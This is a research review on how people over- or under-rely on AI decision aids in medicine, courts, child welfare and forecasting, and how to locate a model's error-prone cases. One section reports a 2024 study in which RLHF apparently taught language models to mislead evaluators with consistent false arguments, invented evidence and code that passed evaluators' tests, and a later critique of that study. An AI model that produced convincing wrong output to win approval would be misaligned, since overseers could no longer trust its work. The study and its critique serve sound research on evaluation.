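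A recommendation may also change how much evidence people want before they decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment with 290 participants that compared a system that makes recommendations with one designed to help people test hypotheses. People who saw recommendations decided on less evidence and made a different mix of errors, and experts were as susceptible as novices. Performance was the same with both systems, so a trial that measured only accuracy would have missed these differences.

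People with no firm answer of their own are especially vulnerable to this influence, and institutions often want human judgement on the very cases that everyone finds hardest. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions that researchers passed to people because a model had low confidence in its answers. The model was wrong on 76. Showing people its two leading answers raised their accuracy where the model was right, but not meaningfully where it was wrong, and in those cases people adopted the wrong answers more often than not.

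### The cost of checking, and too little time

A person who could find an error may still decide not to look for it. Chen and colleagues summarise research by Vasconcelos and others in which people weighed the effort of working through a model's explanation against deferring to the model. If checking takes longer than deciding from scratch, an explanation gives people little reason to check.

Skipping the check can look reasonable to someone who has to do it all day. Suppose a model is wrong in 2% of cases, and a three-minute check catches 40% of the errors. The checker then does 125 checks, or more than six hours of work, for each error caught. That work may be worthwhile for the patient whose tumour the model missed, but the checker gives up the time and rarely catches an error.

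The evidence is mixed on whether heavier workloads make this worse. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did not abandon right answers for wrong AI advice more often under time pressure, but when they did so under pressure, their estimates were further from the truth. They also relied more on the AI overall. The paper cites one earlier experiment in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. It also notes that most research links automation bias to doing several things at once, but that the bias appears in single tasks too, perhaps where the output is hard to verify. More time would therefore not be enough if people had no good way to check the output.

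### Looking for something that is rarely there

People miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which reducing the share of bags that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. Breast cancer is rarer still, with about 115 cases per 100,000 in Australia. *The message matters* cites estimates that initial screening misses 20–40% of cancers, and low prevalence appears to be one of the causes.

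*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* tested whether clinicians who read mammograms miss more cancers when cancer is rare. The clinicians saw the same cancers in what appeared to be their normal work, where about 1% of cases had cancer, and in a laboratory session, where half did. They missed cancers during the apparently normal work that they found in the laboratory. The settings differed in other ways, but the researchers argue that motivation should, if anything, have been higher when the clinicians believed they were reading real patients' mammograms.

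People may miss rare things partly because repeatedly answering "nothing there" makes them quicker to give that answer, and they give it before they have looked properly. The habit is hard to break because it is usually sensible to be reluctant to report something very rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that this effect also appears in airport security staff and in drivers looking for hazards, and that researchers have found it hard to reduce.

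Adding more reviewers won't necessarily solve the problem either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) argues that data labelers who see the same low rate of positive cases tend to develop the same bias. They then tend to miss the same cases, so combining their answers does not cancel out the errors. This may also help explain why Skitka's two-person crews did no better than people working alone.

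A good model's errors are also rare targets. If the low-prevalence effect applies to them, people will correct a smaller share of errors as the model improves, which would make the break-even condition for human oversight even harder to meet. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments tested rare objects and diagnoses, not rare model errors. But it is a reason to be wary of laboratory correction rates. The model in the think-aloud study was wrong in 37.5% of cases, and staff whose model is wrong in one case in fifty may well catch a smaller share of its errors.

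### Prose that gives no sign of error

In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating language models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations, none of which shows that an answer is correct. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, explanations similarly increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. People who saw explanations were also more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

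People may be able to tell that an AI has changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Of the 185 medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did.

Fluency itself may cause people to miss errors, but this is less certain. *Augmentation or erosion* calls it a plausible concern that none of the studies it identified had tested directly. A direct test would present the same wrong answer in polished and in halting prose and compare how often people accepted it.

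### A trial with planted errors

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) measured automation bias in 44 physicians from several medical institutions in Pakistan as they used a language model. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases, and could consult conventional resources and recommendations from GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. The other 22 received the recommendations unaltered.

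Three physicians who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. They looked at the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gives these results:

| | Unaltered recommendations | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
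|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis right | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages cover all six vignettes. If the errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, the reasoning score on those fell by about 28 points. Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician, which calls the problem a "fluency trap". Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the physicians. It may still have helped, but the trial couldn't measure this because every participant had been trained. The same group has since tested a warning signal on 72 physicians in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*.

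Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that bad information from any source misleads people in this way. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note may well follow it too. If so, the trial measured how physicians respond to bad advice in general. The trial's design cannot rule this out, because every recommendation came from an automated system.

A third group could separate the two interpretations. Its members would receive the same recommendations, including the errors in three vignettes, but would believe that they came from a human colleague. If their scores fell as far as those of physicians given flawed ChatGPT advice, bad information would explain the whole result. If their scores fell less, automation would account for the difference. A fourth group would need to see the unaltered recommendations under a colleague's name, in case physicians pay more or less attention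 to colleagues in general.

The trial also had no group that worked without recommendations. The physicians who saw unaltered recommendations probably benefited from them, so part of the 14-point gap may come from help the other group did not get, and only the rest from the harm of wrong advice. Patients would be harmed equally on either reading, but the remedy might differ. If physicians are misled by bad advice from anyone, they need ways to verify a diagnosis more than lessons about AI.

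### Training on human approval

Developers commonly improve a language model by training it on human approval, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate the model's outputs, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict the ratings, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. If raters approve some wrong answers because they look right, the training can reward answers for looking right.

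Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong outputs harder for people to notice. In one task, 35 people had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a long passage, along with its argument for the answer. In the other, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program the model had written was correct, and could run tests on it. RLHF barely improved the model's accuracy, but evaluators accepted many more of its wrong outputs after the training than before.

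| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with a reward model trained for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with a reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, rewarded for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators put in as much effort after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training. But the training had removed many of the signs of an error. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found its invented evidence more convincing. Its wrong programs were harder to read and now passed all the tests that the evaluators wrote, though they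 still failed more thorough ones. When the researchers rewarded the model for being correct instead, it misled people far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later cast doubt on how far this applies to normal training. The code they inspected cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from what remained, and the reward model did not see the passage at all. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound right. They then repeated the training for the general-preferences version of the question task, with full passages and a newer model, Llama 3.1. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy.

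They did not repeat the evaluations by people or retrain models for the other two rows of the table. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy fell back to little better than chance, yet the model still did not gain reward by becoming less accurate. So the missing text alone does not explain the original result. *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team say that cutting long texts is common where computing power is limited, and that they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model on purpose because real evaluators have no time to check long documents.

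The 2024 figures are therefore best read as showing what can happen when a model learns from judges who cannot check its claims. They are poor evidence that RLHF normally has this effect, or that current models mislead people to the same extent. But Chandna and colleagues accept that training on user feedback has produced misleading models in commercial use. A hospital or court that tuned a model on its own staff's approvals would run a similar risk if the staff approved outputs without checking them.

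## When people trust a model too much or too little

People's general opinion of a model and their worries about being blamed carry over from case to case, and can change how often they follow its output regardless of a particular case's merits. People followed machines too readily in the cockpit studies, but forecasting researchers found that people abandoned algorithms that were better than the human alternative.

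### Giving up on an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested when people will use a statistical model to make forecasts. One task was to predict how well MBA students would do, based on their admissions data. Participants first saw forecasts made by the model, a person, both or neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had also seen it beat the person. Nobody can predict students' performance perfectly, so these participants had seen the model make mistakes, and people were less forgiving of these than of a person's larger ones.

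Giving people some control over an algorithm's output can reduce their aversion to it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites later work in which people knowingly gave up some accuracy to have a say in the algorithm's output.

By contrast, *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that lay people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than from a person, for example when forecasting which songs would be popular. Experienced forecasters gave less weight to the algorithm's advice, which made their forecasts less accurate.

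These results are compatible. Dietvorst's participants turned against a model after watching it err, whereas Logg's generally took advice without learning whether earlier advice had been right. People may start with a good opinion of algorithms and then lose it. The preference for algorithms in Logg's experiments also weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, as doctors and judges usually do.

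However, people sometimes keep relying on a system after seeing it make errors. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, describe a 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people's trust ratings fell after the AI made errors, but their reliance fell less. In a virtual-reality study reported in Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger*, nearly three in five participants followed a robot into danger in a burning building after watching it lose its way and admit its mistakes. The study is weak evidence about hospitals or courts, because people in a simulated fire risk nothing and may see no better guide.

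### How much an observed error costs

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) measured how errors change reliance by asking people to bid for the use of an AI tool (*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*). They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram from a written prompt. One, three or five of the attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, where each success earned them $0.50. For each diagram the computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid it and used the tool. Under these rules, the best strategy is to bid exactly what you think using the tool is worth.

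| Errors seen in ten attempts | $0.50 × success rate seen | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 3 | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 5 | $0.25 | $0.21 |

The middle column shows what the chance would be worth to someone who expected the success rate to stay the same and did not mind risk. Bids were lower than this throughout, and the gap was widest for the best tool. Participants had to write their own prompts, which takes effort and may fail, so low bids were not necessarily a mistake. Bids also changed little in response to errors. Four extra errors in ten attempts lowered the average bid by $0.06, although the drop in success rate would have justified a cut of $0.20. Some of this caution is reasonable, since ten attempts are not much evidence, but people did not abandon the tool after a few failures.

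The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy tasks to do more damage. AI systems fail at some tasks people find easy and succeed at others people find hard, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. Failing at an easy task might therefore make a tool seem unpredictable.

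An exploratory analysis did find that participants who rarely or never followed material about AI bid significantly less after five errors if the errors had been on easy tasks rather than hard ones. Errors on easy tasks also lowered participants' expectations of AI in general more than errors on hard tasks did, so participants may have thought less of the tool without cutting their bids. The failures in every group followed a simple pattern that people could spot, and failures with no visible pattern might discourage them more.

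A person's estimate of a model's reliability can fail to rise and fall with the real reliability (poor sensitivity) or fail to match it (poor calibration). Someone who rates a 70% reliable decision aid at 50% and a 90% reliable one at 70% is sensitive but badly calibrated. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* (*Human Factors*, 2026) evaluated both sensitivity and calibration while varying how much exposure people had to a decision aid and how noticeable its errors were.

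People can learn how far to trust an aid by using it. Yu and colleagues (2019) found that people's trust in a simple decision aid started at different levels but approached the aid's accuracy with repeated use. Without that experience, people often underestimate an imperfect aid, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* suggests that this may be because they expect automation to be perfect. But people may also keep depending on an aid that is less than about 75% reliable when they would do better to ignore it, according to *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007). If reliance changes less than reliability does, as it did in the bidding experiment, people will underuse good aids and overuse poor ones.

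According to the same paper, how much people depend on a model varies with how obvious its errors are. People who never learn the right answers can judge a model only by the outputs they disagree with. If a model makes ten mistakes in 100 cases and someone notices a third of them, they will count about three. If they also dispute many correct outputs, they may think the model is worse than it is.

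A gradual decline is even harder to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) analyses data from 60 people whose aid could lose 5% or 10% of its reliability without warning. When an aid's reliability falls from 90% to 85%, the expected number of errors in 20 cases rises from two to three, and nobody could distinguish that from bad luck.

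### Radiologists and the weight of the model's evidence

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026, first released in 2023) provides some of the best evidence of under-reliance among professionals. In the study, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without an AI's estimated probability of each disease. The AI's estimates were based only on the X-ray. Five experienced chest specialists also assessed every case, and their average judgement served as the right answer.

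The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, whereas seeing clinical history did. Their estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they were not ignoring it. They had also seen evidence of its performance and 50 examples of its output, and only 16% thought it was inaccurate, so showing people that a model is good is apparently not enough to make them use it well.

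To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' estimates with those of an ideal reasoner. Their model uses odds, so that a 40% chance of disease becomes odds of 2 to 3. The evidence from the AI is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable its output would be if the patient had the disease than if the patient did not. In logarithms, the model is

> log odds after seeing the AI = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + *d* × log(odds from own information)

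An ideal reasoner gives full weight to both the AI's output (*b* = 1) and their own information (*d* = 1), and calculates the likelihood ratio of the AI's output given what they already know. Agarwal and colleagues call it automation neglect when *b* is smaller than *d*, meaning the person gives the AI too little weight relative to their own information. They call it automation bias when *b* is larger, which is narrower than the term's usual meaning. People make a separate mistake, signal dependence neglect, when they treat the AI's output as independent evidence even though it and their own judgement partly rest on the same features of the image.

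Suppose a radiologist sees a shadow on an X-ray and estimates a 40% chance of disease. The AI then gives an output that is nine times as likely in patients with the disease as in patients without it. If this were independent evidence, her odds should rise from 2:3 to 6:1, or 86%. A radiologist with *b* = 0.5 and *d* = 1 multiplies her odds by only three, the square root of nine, so they rise to 2:1, or 67%. But if the AI was responding to the same shadow, its output may be only 1.2 times as likely with the disease as without it once the shadow is accounted for, and the correct probability is then 44%. She would be too confident even though she gave the AI's evidence half its apparent weight, and she might order an unnecessary treatment.

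In the model that best fitted the radiologists' estimates, they both underweighted the AI's predictions and treated evidence they shared with the AI as independent. Agarwal and colleagues prove that people who only underweight an AI still benefit from seeing its predictions, because they adjust their estimates in the right direction, though not far enough. Treating shared evidence as independent can make them worse off in some cases. Encouraging staff to trust the AI more would address only the underweighting, and in the example it would push the radiologist further from the correct probability.

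The experiment measured agreement with specialists, not with a definitive test, and most of its radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely. The AI was a 2019 academic system, so the size of the effect could differ with a newer one. The result contrasts with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which even very experienced radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. The two results are consistent if radiologists move part of the way towards whatever answer the AI gives, which is too little when it is right and too much when it is wrong.

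### Confidence, expertise and pressure

In Agarwal's experiment, AI assistance helped radiologists who were uncertain and harmed those who were confident. It also helped when the AI's predictions were confident and did harm when they were uncertain. A confident radiologist has little to gain from an uncertain prediction, but may move towards it anyway. People who overrate their ability tend to make the opposite mistake and dismiss advice they need, so confidence leads to better reliance only if it matches ability.

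Consulting a model is riskier for people who have no answer of their own. IBM's *Why wrong AI advice makes people more certain* reports experiments, not yet peer reviewed, in which people answered questions about small visual details in films. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong. People could decline to answer, and in the first experiment they did so 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. Across the experiments, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it, while confidence was 2.5 times as high with it. Rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people more cautious but didn't remove the effect. The participants had no professional duty to be careful, and accuracy fell much more than it would in ordinary use because the AI was nearly always wrong.

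Wrong advice can also do harm that doesn't show up in average scores. Illingworth (2026), in *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes*, describes a study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute in which 416 people judged AI outputs. They were right 62.5% of the time alone, 61.7% with one AI assistant and 64.5% with another. But where the AI was wrong, the share of errors they caught fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Similarly, Agarwal's radiologists showed no average change because gains on some cases offset losses on others.

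Expertise affects whether people trust a model too much or too little. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than novices did, but the professional forecasters in Logg's study discounted good advice. Experts need a reason to disagree that the model has not already taken into account. Otherwise, the confidence that helps them reject bad advice will also lead them to reject good advice.

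De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research suggesting that complex tasks and time pressure increase over-reliance, but the experiments in *Stuck on Suggestions* gave conflicting results on time pressure. Someone short of time will probably use whichever judgement is quicker, their own or the model's. If the model's answer is already on the screen, following it is usually quicker, but an experienced doctor may find it quicker to ignore a long explanation.

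### Judges who depart from risk scores

Some American courts give judges a score that estimates how likely a defendant is to be rearrested or miss a court date if released before trial. Supporters expected the scores to cause a sharp, lasting drop in the number of people in jail. De-Arteaga and colleagues report that later studies found either no effect or a much smaller one than hoped, and that researchers largely attribute this to wide variation in how closely judges followed the recommendations.

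In a 2019 study of Kentucky that De-Arteaga and colleagues describe, Albright found that racial differences in detention grew after judges began receiving the scores. Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

These overrides are not necessarily under-reliance, since a judge may have relevant information that the score leaves out. It is also hard to tell whether an override was a mistake, because we can't observe what jailed defendants would have done if released (the selective labels problem). But the racial pattern makes it difficult to believe that judges overrode the scores only when they had better information.

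De-Arteaga and colleagues also describe research on sentencing recommendations in Maryland that contained human mistakes. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offenders. This shows that people who can override bad advice in one direction may not be as good at overriding it in the other. Because people made these errors, the research cannot show how judges treat a computer's mistakes.

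### Call screeners who overrode wrong scores

De-Arteaga and colleagues found more encouraging evidence in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to send for investigation. Since August 2016, a computer has given most cases a risk score from 1 to 20, based on government records about the children and adults involved. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is above a threshold, the case is labeled "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still turn it away if a supervisor approves.

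The county later discovered that a fault had fed wrong data into the calculation, often zeros in place of the correct counts. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen, using 11,802 calls from before and after the scores were introduced. Creating such errors on purpose would have been unethical, so the fault gave researchers a rare chance to study them in real decisions.

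The workers used the scores. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the change, but the share they investigated of cases whose correct score was above the threshold rose from 58% to 71%. They also noticed many errors, particularly when the score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. When a case should have carried the mandatory label, they were about as likely to investigate it however low its displayed score was.

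Workers were less successful when the score was too high. They investigated 66% of all cases that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake. They resisted the wrong labels somewhat more, but still followed most of them.

A score is "wrong" here if it differs from the one the computer should have calculated, and even that score is only an estimate of the danger to a child. The investigations provide a partial check. Among the families they investigated in the 11-to-15 range, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. But the recalculated scores sometimes used information that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected perpetrator was, so the workers may have been somewhat less skilled than they appear.

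The workers had several advantages over most people in laboratory experiments:

- They had evidence that the computer had not used, because they had heard the call.
- They could open the original records, which were still correct when the score was not. A worker who saw a long history of welfare involvement and a low score had an obvious reason for doubt.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the scores existed, so they knew how to interpret the records.
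- The final decision was theirs, even if they sometimes needed a supervisor to agree.

Skitka's students also had accurate gauges but had no comparable experience doing the job without the aid. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment had years of practice, but they and the AI were often interpreting the same image. The call workers had both experience and independent evidence. De-Arteaga and colleagues could not test which advantage mattered, and they ask whether workers hired after the scores were introduced would do as well. Long-serving staff might also lose some of their skill after months of using the scores.

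The display showed only a score, not the data behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think showing the data might have exposed the fault, or might have persuaded workers that they didn't need to open the records themselves.

They also suggest that the kind of task influences which error is more common. Researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where there is a right answer that people could in principle know, and algorithm aversion mostly in predictions about what people will do. Allegheny's workers used the scores selectively when making predictions, while Agarwal's radiologists underweighted the AI when making diagnoses. The distinction may describe the research better than it predicts how people will behave in a particular job.

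### Who takes the blame

A person can have good reason to think a model is wrong and still follow it to avoid blame. Consider a choice between two options, and let *p* be the probability that the model is wrong, in the person's own estimation. Let *B*ₒ be the blame for wrongly overriding the model and *B*_f the blame for wrongly following it. The expected blame is (1 − *p*)*B*ₒ for overriding and *pB*_f for following, so someone who wants to minimise blame will override only if

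> *p* > *B*ₒ / (*B*ₒ + *B*_f)

If people are blamed three times as much for wrongly overriding a model as for wrongly following it, they will follow it until they are more than 75% sure that it is wrong. If the ratio is reversed, they will override it once they are more than 25% sure. An institution that demands a written reason for every override, but none for following the model, pushes its staff to rely on it too much.

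This is a simplified account of people's motives, and the evidence on blame is thin. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias, but when Mosier and colleagues tried to vary pilots' accountability, they found no significant difference. In Allegheny County, requiring a supervisor's approval may explain some of the rise in investigations of high-scoring cases, but the scores were introduced at the same time and might have had that effect by themselves.

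Serious consequences may also make people wary of a model. Fike and colleagues describe an experiment by Fahnenstich and colleagues in which trust in AI fell relative to trust in human advisers when the risk was high, though actual reliance changed less. One possible reason is that people can share the blame for a bad decision with a colleague but not with an algorithm.

### Conditions that push towards each error

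In this table, "moderate" means at least one substantial experiment or field study supports the effect, and "weak" means the evidence is indirect, conflicting or limited to an artificial setting.

| Condition | Likely effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The person has seen the model make mistakes | More under-reliance | Moderate: Dietvorst's experiments and the bids in Anthis and colleagues, though reliance sometimes barely falls |
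| The model's errors are hard to notice | More over-reliance | Weak: mostly inference from work on how obvious errors are |
| The person has no firm answer of their own | More over-reliance | Moderate: the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues and the film-question experiments |
| The person overrates their own ability | More under-reliance | Weak |
| The person is an expert | Less over-reliance, possibly more under-reliance | Moderate for the first: radiology experiments. Weak for the second: professional forecasters |
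| The person and the model use the same evidence, and the person treats them as independent | Over-reliance on some cases, even if the person underweights the model overall | Moderate: Agarwal and colleagues |
| The person has independent evidence and experience of deciding without the model | Less over-reliance | Moderate for the combination: De-Arteaga and colleagues, without a controlled test of either part |
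| There is little time | Probably more over-reliance | Weak: experiments disagree |
| Overriding needs approval or a written reason | More over-reliance | Weak: plausible, but confounded in Allegheny County |
| The person must answer to others for the result | Less over-reliance | Weak: results conflict |
| The stakes are high | Possibly more under-reliance | Weak: trust changes more than behaviour |

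## Finding where a model fails before people rely on it

In the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, people rejected most wrong predictions when they could see that the model had also failed on two similar cases. In the workplace, somebody has to find those failures first, and a model's overall accuracy doesn't show where they are.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, asked a language model 160 questions about codes hidden in documents full of tables, and it answered 102 (64%) correctly. The model was wrong 7.5% of the time when getting from a project to its code took one look-up, and 65% of the time when it took three. Someone who knew only the 64% figure would trust the model too little on questions that took one look-up and far too much on those that took three.

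### Local cases, right answers and groups

The basic procedure for finding such differences needs no special software:

1. Collect cases from the place where people will use the model, leaving out any that the developer used to train it.
2. Establish the right answer to each case without looking at the model's output.
3. Split the cases into groups that staff could recognise while working, such as patients under 40 or scans from an older machine.
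4. Count the model's right and wrong outputs in each group, and rank the groups.

A model usually does better on its training cases than on new ones, so including training cases in a test overstates its performance. Buyers of commercial models rarely know what data the developer used for training, which is a reason to prefer recent local records for testing. The groups of cases where the model is found to fail have to be recognisable at the time of the decision, because a warning about "patients who later turn out to have a second disease" doesn't help a doctor who doesn't yet know which patients those are.

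For the ranking, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, use two measures:

> coverage = wrong outputs in the group / all wrong outputs
>
> error ratio = wrong outputs in the group / right outputs in the group

Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and 45 of the errors fall in a group of 120 cases. The group's coverage is 45%. The model was right on the other 75 cases in the group, so the error ratio is 45/75, or 0.6. Outside the group, it made 55 errors in 880 cases, an error rate of about 6%. Staff who remembered this group would know that about an eighth of the cases contain nearly half the errors.

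Either measure is misleading by itself. A group containing every case has 100% coverage but is useless as a warning, and a group containing only one case that the model got wrong has an infinite error ratio. One method that Stringham and colleagues tested therefore multiplies the two measures, which gives 0.27 for the group of 120 and 0.11 for all cases.

They treat an error ratio of 0.5, or one wrong output in three, as high enough to be worth teaching. They also say the threshold should depend on the setting, and one wrong output in four may deserve a warning in medical diagnosis. But a warning doesn't mean people should ignore the model. In the group of 120, the model is still right 62.5% of the time, so people who ignored it there would do better only if they were right more often than that on their own.

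### Small groups and lucky finds

Error ratios from small groups are very uncertain. The table adds a group of 12 cases to the same example, with 95% confidence intervals calculated by the Wilson method, which is standard for proportions.

| Group | Cases | Wrong | Coverage | Error ratio | 95% interval for the error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,000 | 100 | 100% | 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.14 |
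| Larger group | 120 | 45 | 45% | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.87 |
| Small group | 12 | 5 | 5% | 0.71 | 0.24 to 2.1 |

The small group has the highest error ratio, but the data are compatible with anything from one wrong output in five to two in three. If an expert reclassified one case, the ratio would change to 0.5 or 1.0.

Searching through many groups makes this worse. Suppose someone splits the 1,000 cases into groups of 12 at random. On average, about two of the 83 groups will contain four or more errors, and so reach an error ratio of 0.5, by chance alone. An analyst who looked only at the worst groups would probably find something they seemed to have in common.

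Repantis and colleagues propose a check against such lucky finds. The analyst lists yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors, then splits the cases into two halves. In the first half, the analyst measures how much the error rate differs between cases with and without each property. A computer then shuffles the yes and no labels among the cases to create decoy properties, which show how large a difference can arise by chance. Suppose there are 10 real properties and 200 decoys, and four decoys exceed some threshold. By chance alone, about 0.2 of the 10 real properties would exceed it, so if six do, roughly 3% of those finds are false. The method chooses the lowest threshold that keeps this estimate at or below 10%. It reports a property that passes only if the second half of the cases shows a difference in the same direction of at least 10 percentage points.

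In the table-reading test, the method confirmed six error patterns, five of which involved long look-ups. It confirmed none in samples of 150 and 115 questions from two public benchmarks, even though the model got nearly half of those questions wrong. Those errors may still have followed patterns. In simulations with samples of this size, the method confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. With 150 or 160 cases, it found a difference 80% of the time only when the difference reached about 36 points. So if an institution tests a model on 150 cases and finds no weak spots, it has ruled out only very large ones.

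The decoys are not essential. Benjamini–Hochberg, a standard statistical correction for testing many groups, found the same six patterns and raised fewer false alarms on simulated data with no patterns. The second half of the data matters more than the decoys, because it reduced false reports with both methods.

### How concentrated errors are

Looking for groups of questions where a model often fails is worthwhile only if its errors cluster. Stringham and colleagues checked this with questions that people had already labelled by topic. Among primary and middle school mathematics problems sorted into 49 skills, GPT-3.5 had five skills with an error ratio of at least 0.5, and these covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. Someone who learned that pattern perfectly would still have no warning of almost 89% of GPT-4o's errors. Both models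 are old, and two are too few to establish a trend, but better models may well have fewer large error patterns.

Stringham and colleagues left one skill out of this analysis because accuracy on it was zero, which would have made its error ratio an extreme outlier. An institution should instead put any group with zero accuracy at the top of its list.

Errors can be far more concentrated in technical work. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026), researchers learned simple text rules that matched the mistakes a small model, Qwen-7B, made when writing code in a format used by compilers. One rule, which looked for three operations that don't exist, matched 35% of the errors. The best three rules matched 51.7%, but all 20 matched only about 74%, leaving about a quarter of the errors that fitted none of them. Mistakes in reading X-rays are rarely as easy to recognise as an invented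 operation.

### Searching for groups that nobody has named

Splitting cases by age or topic requires records of age or topic, and someone has to suspect that they matter. Automated methods try to find error-prone groups without needing those records or a prior suspicion. In most of them, a neural network first turns each case into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that similar cases get similar lists. The method then looks for clusters of errors among the embeddings, and a language model reads examples from each cluster and describes what they share.

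In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) designed a version called IntegrAI that also accounts for how people use the model. For each case, it requires the right answer, the model's answer, the answer a person gives alone, and whether people relied on the model when they had it. Collecting this data takes two preliminary studies, one with the model and one without.

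The algorithm then looks for regions. A region is a neighbourhood in the embedding space, defined by a centre, a radius and a set of weights for the different dimensions, together with one piece of advice: use the model here, or ignore it. The space includes the model's output as well as the case, so a region can be something like "night-time photos in which the model sees no traffic light". Each region has to satisfy three constraints:

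- **Size.** In one of the paper's tests, a region had to contain at least 1% of the cases, so that it was worth learning, and at most 20%, so that it was specific.
- **Agreement.** The same advice had to be best for at least 80% of the cases in the region.
- **Gain.** Following the advice had to produce fewer errors than what people already did, by at least a set amount.

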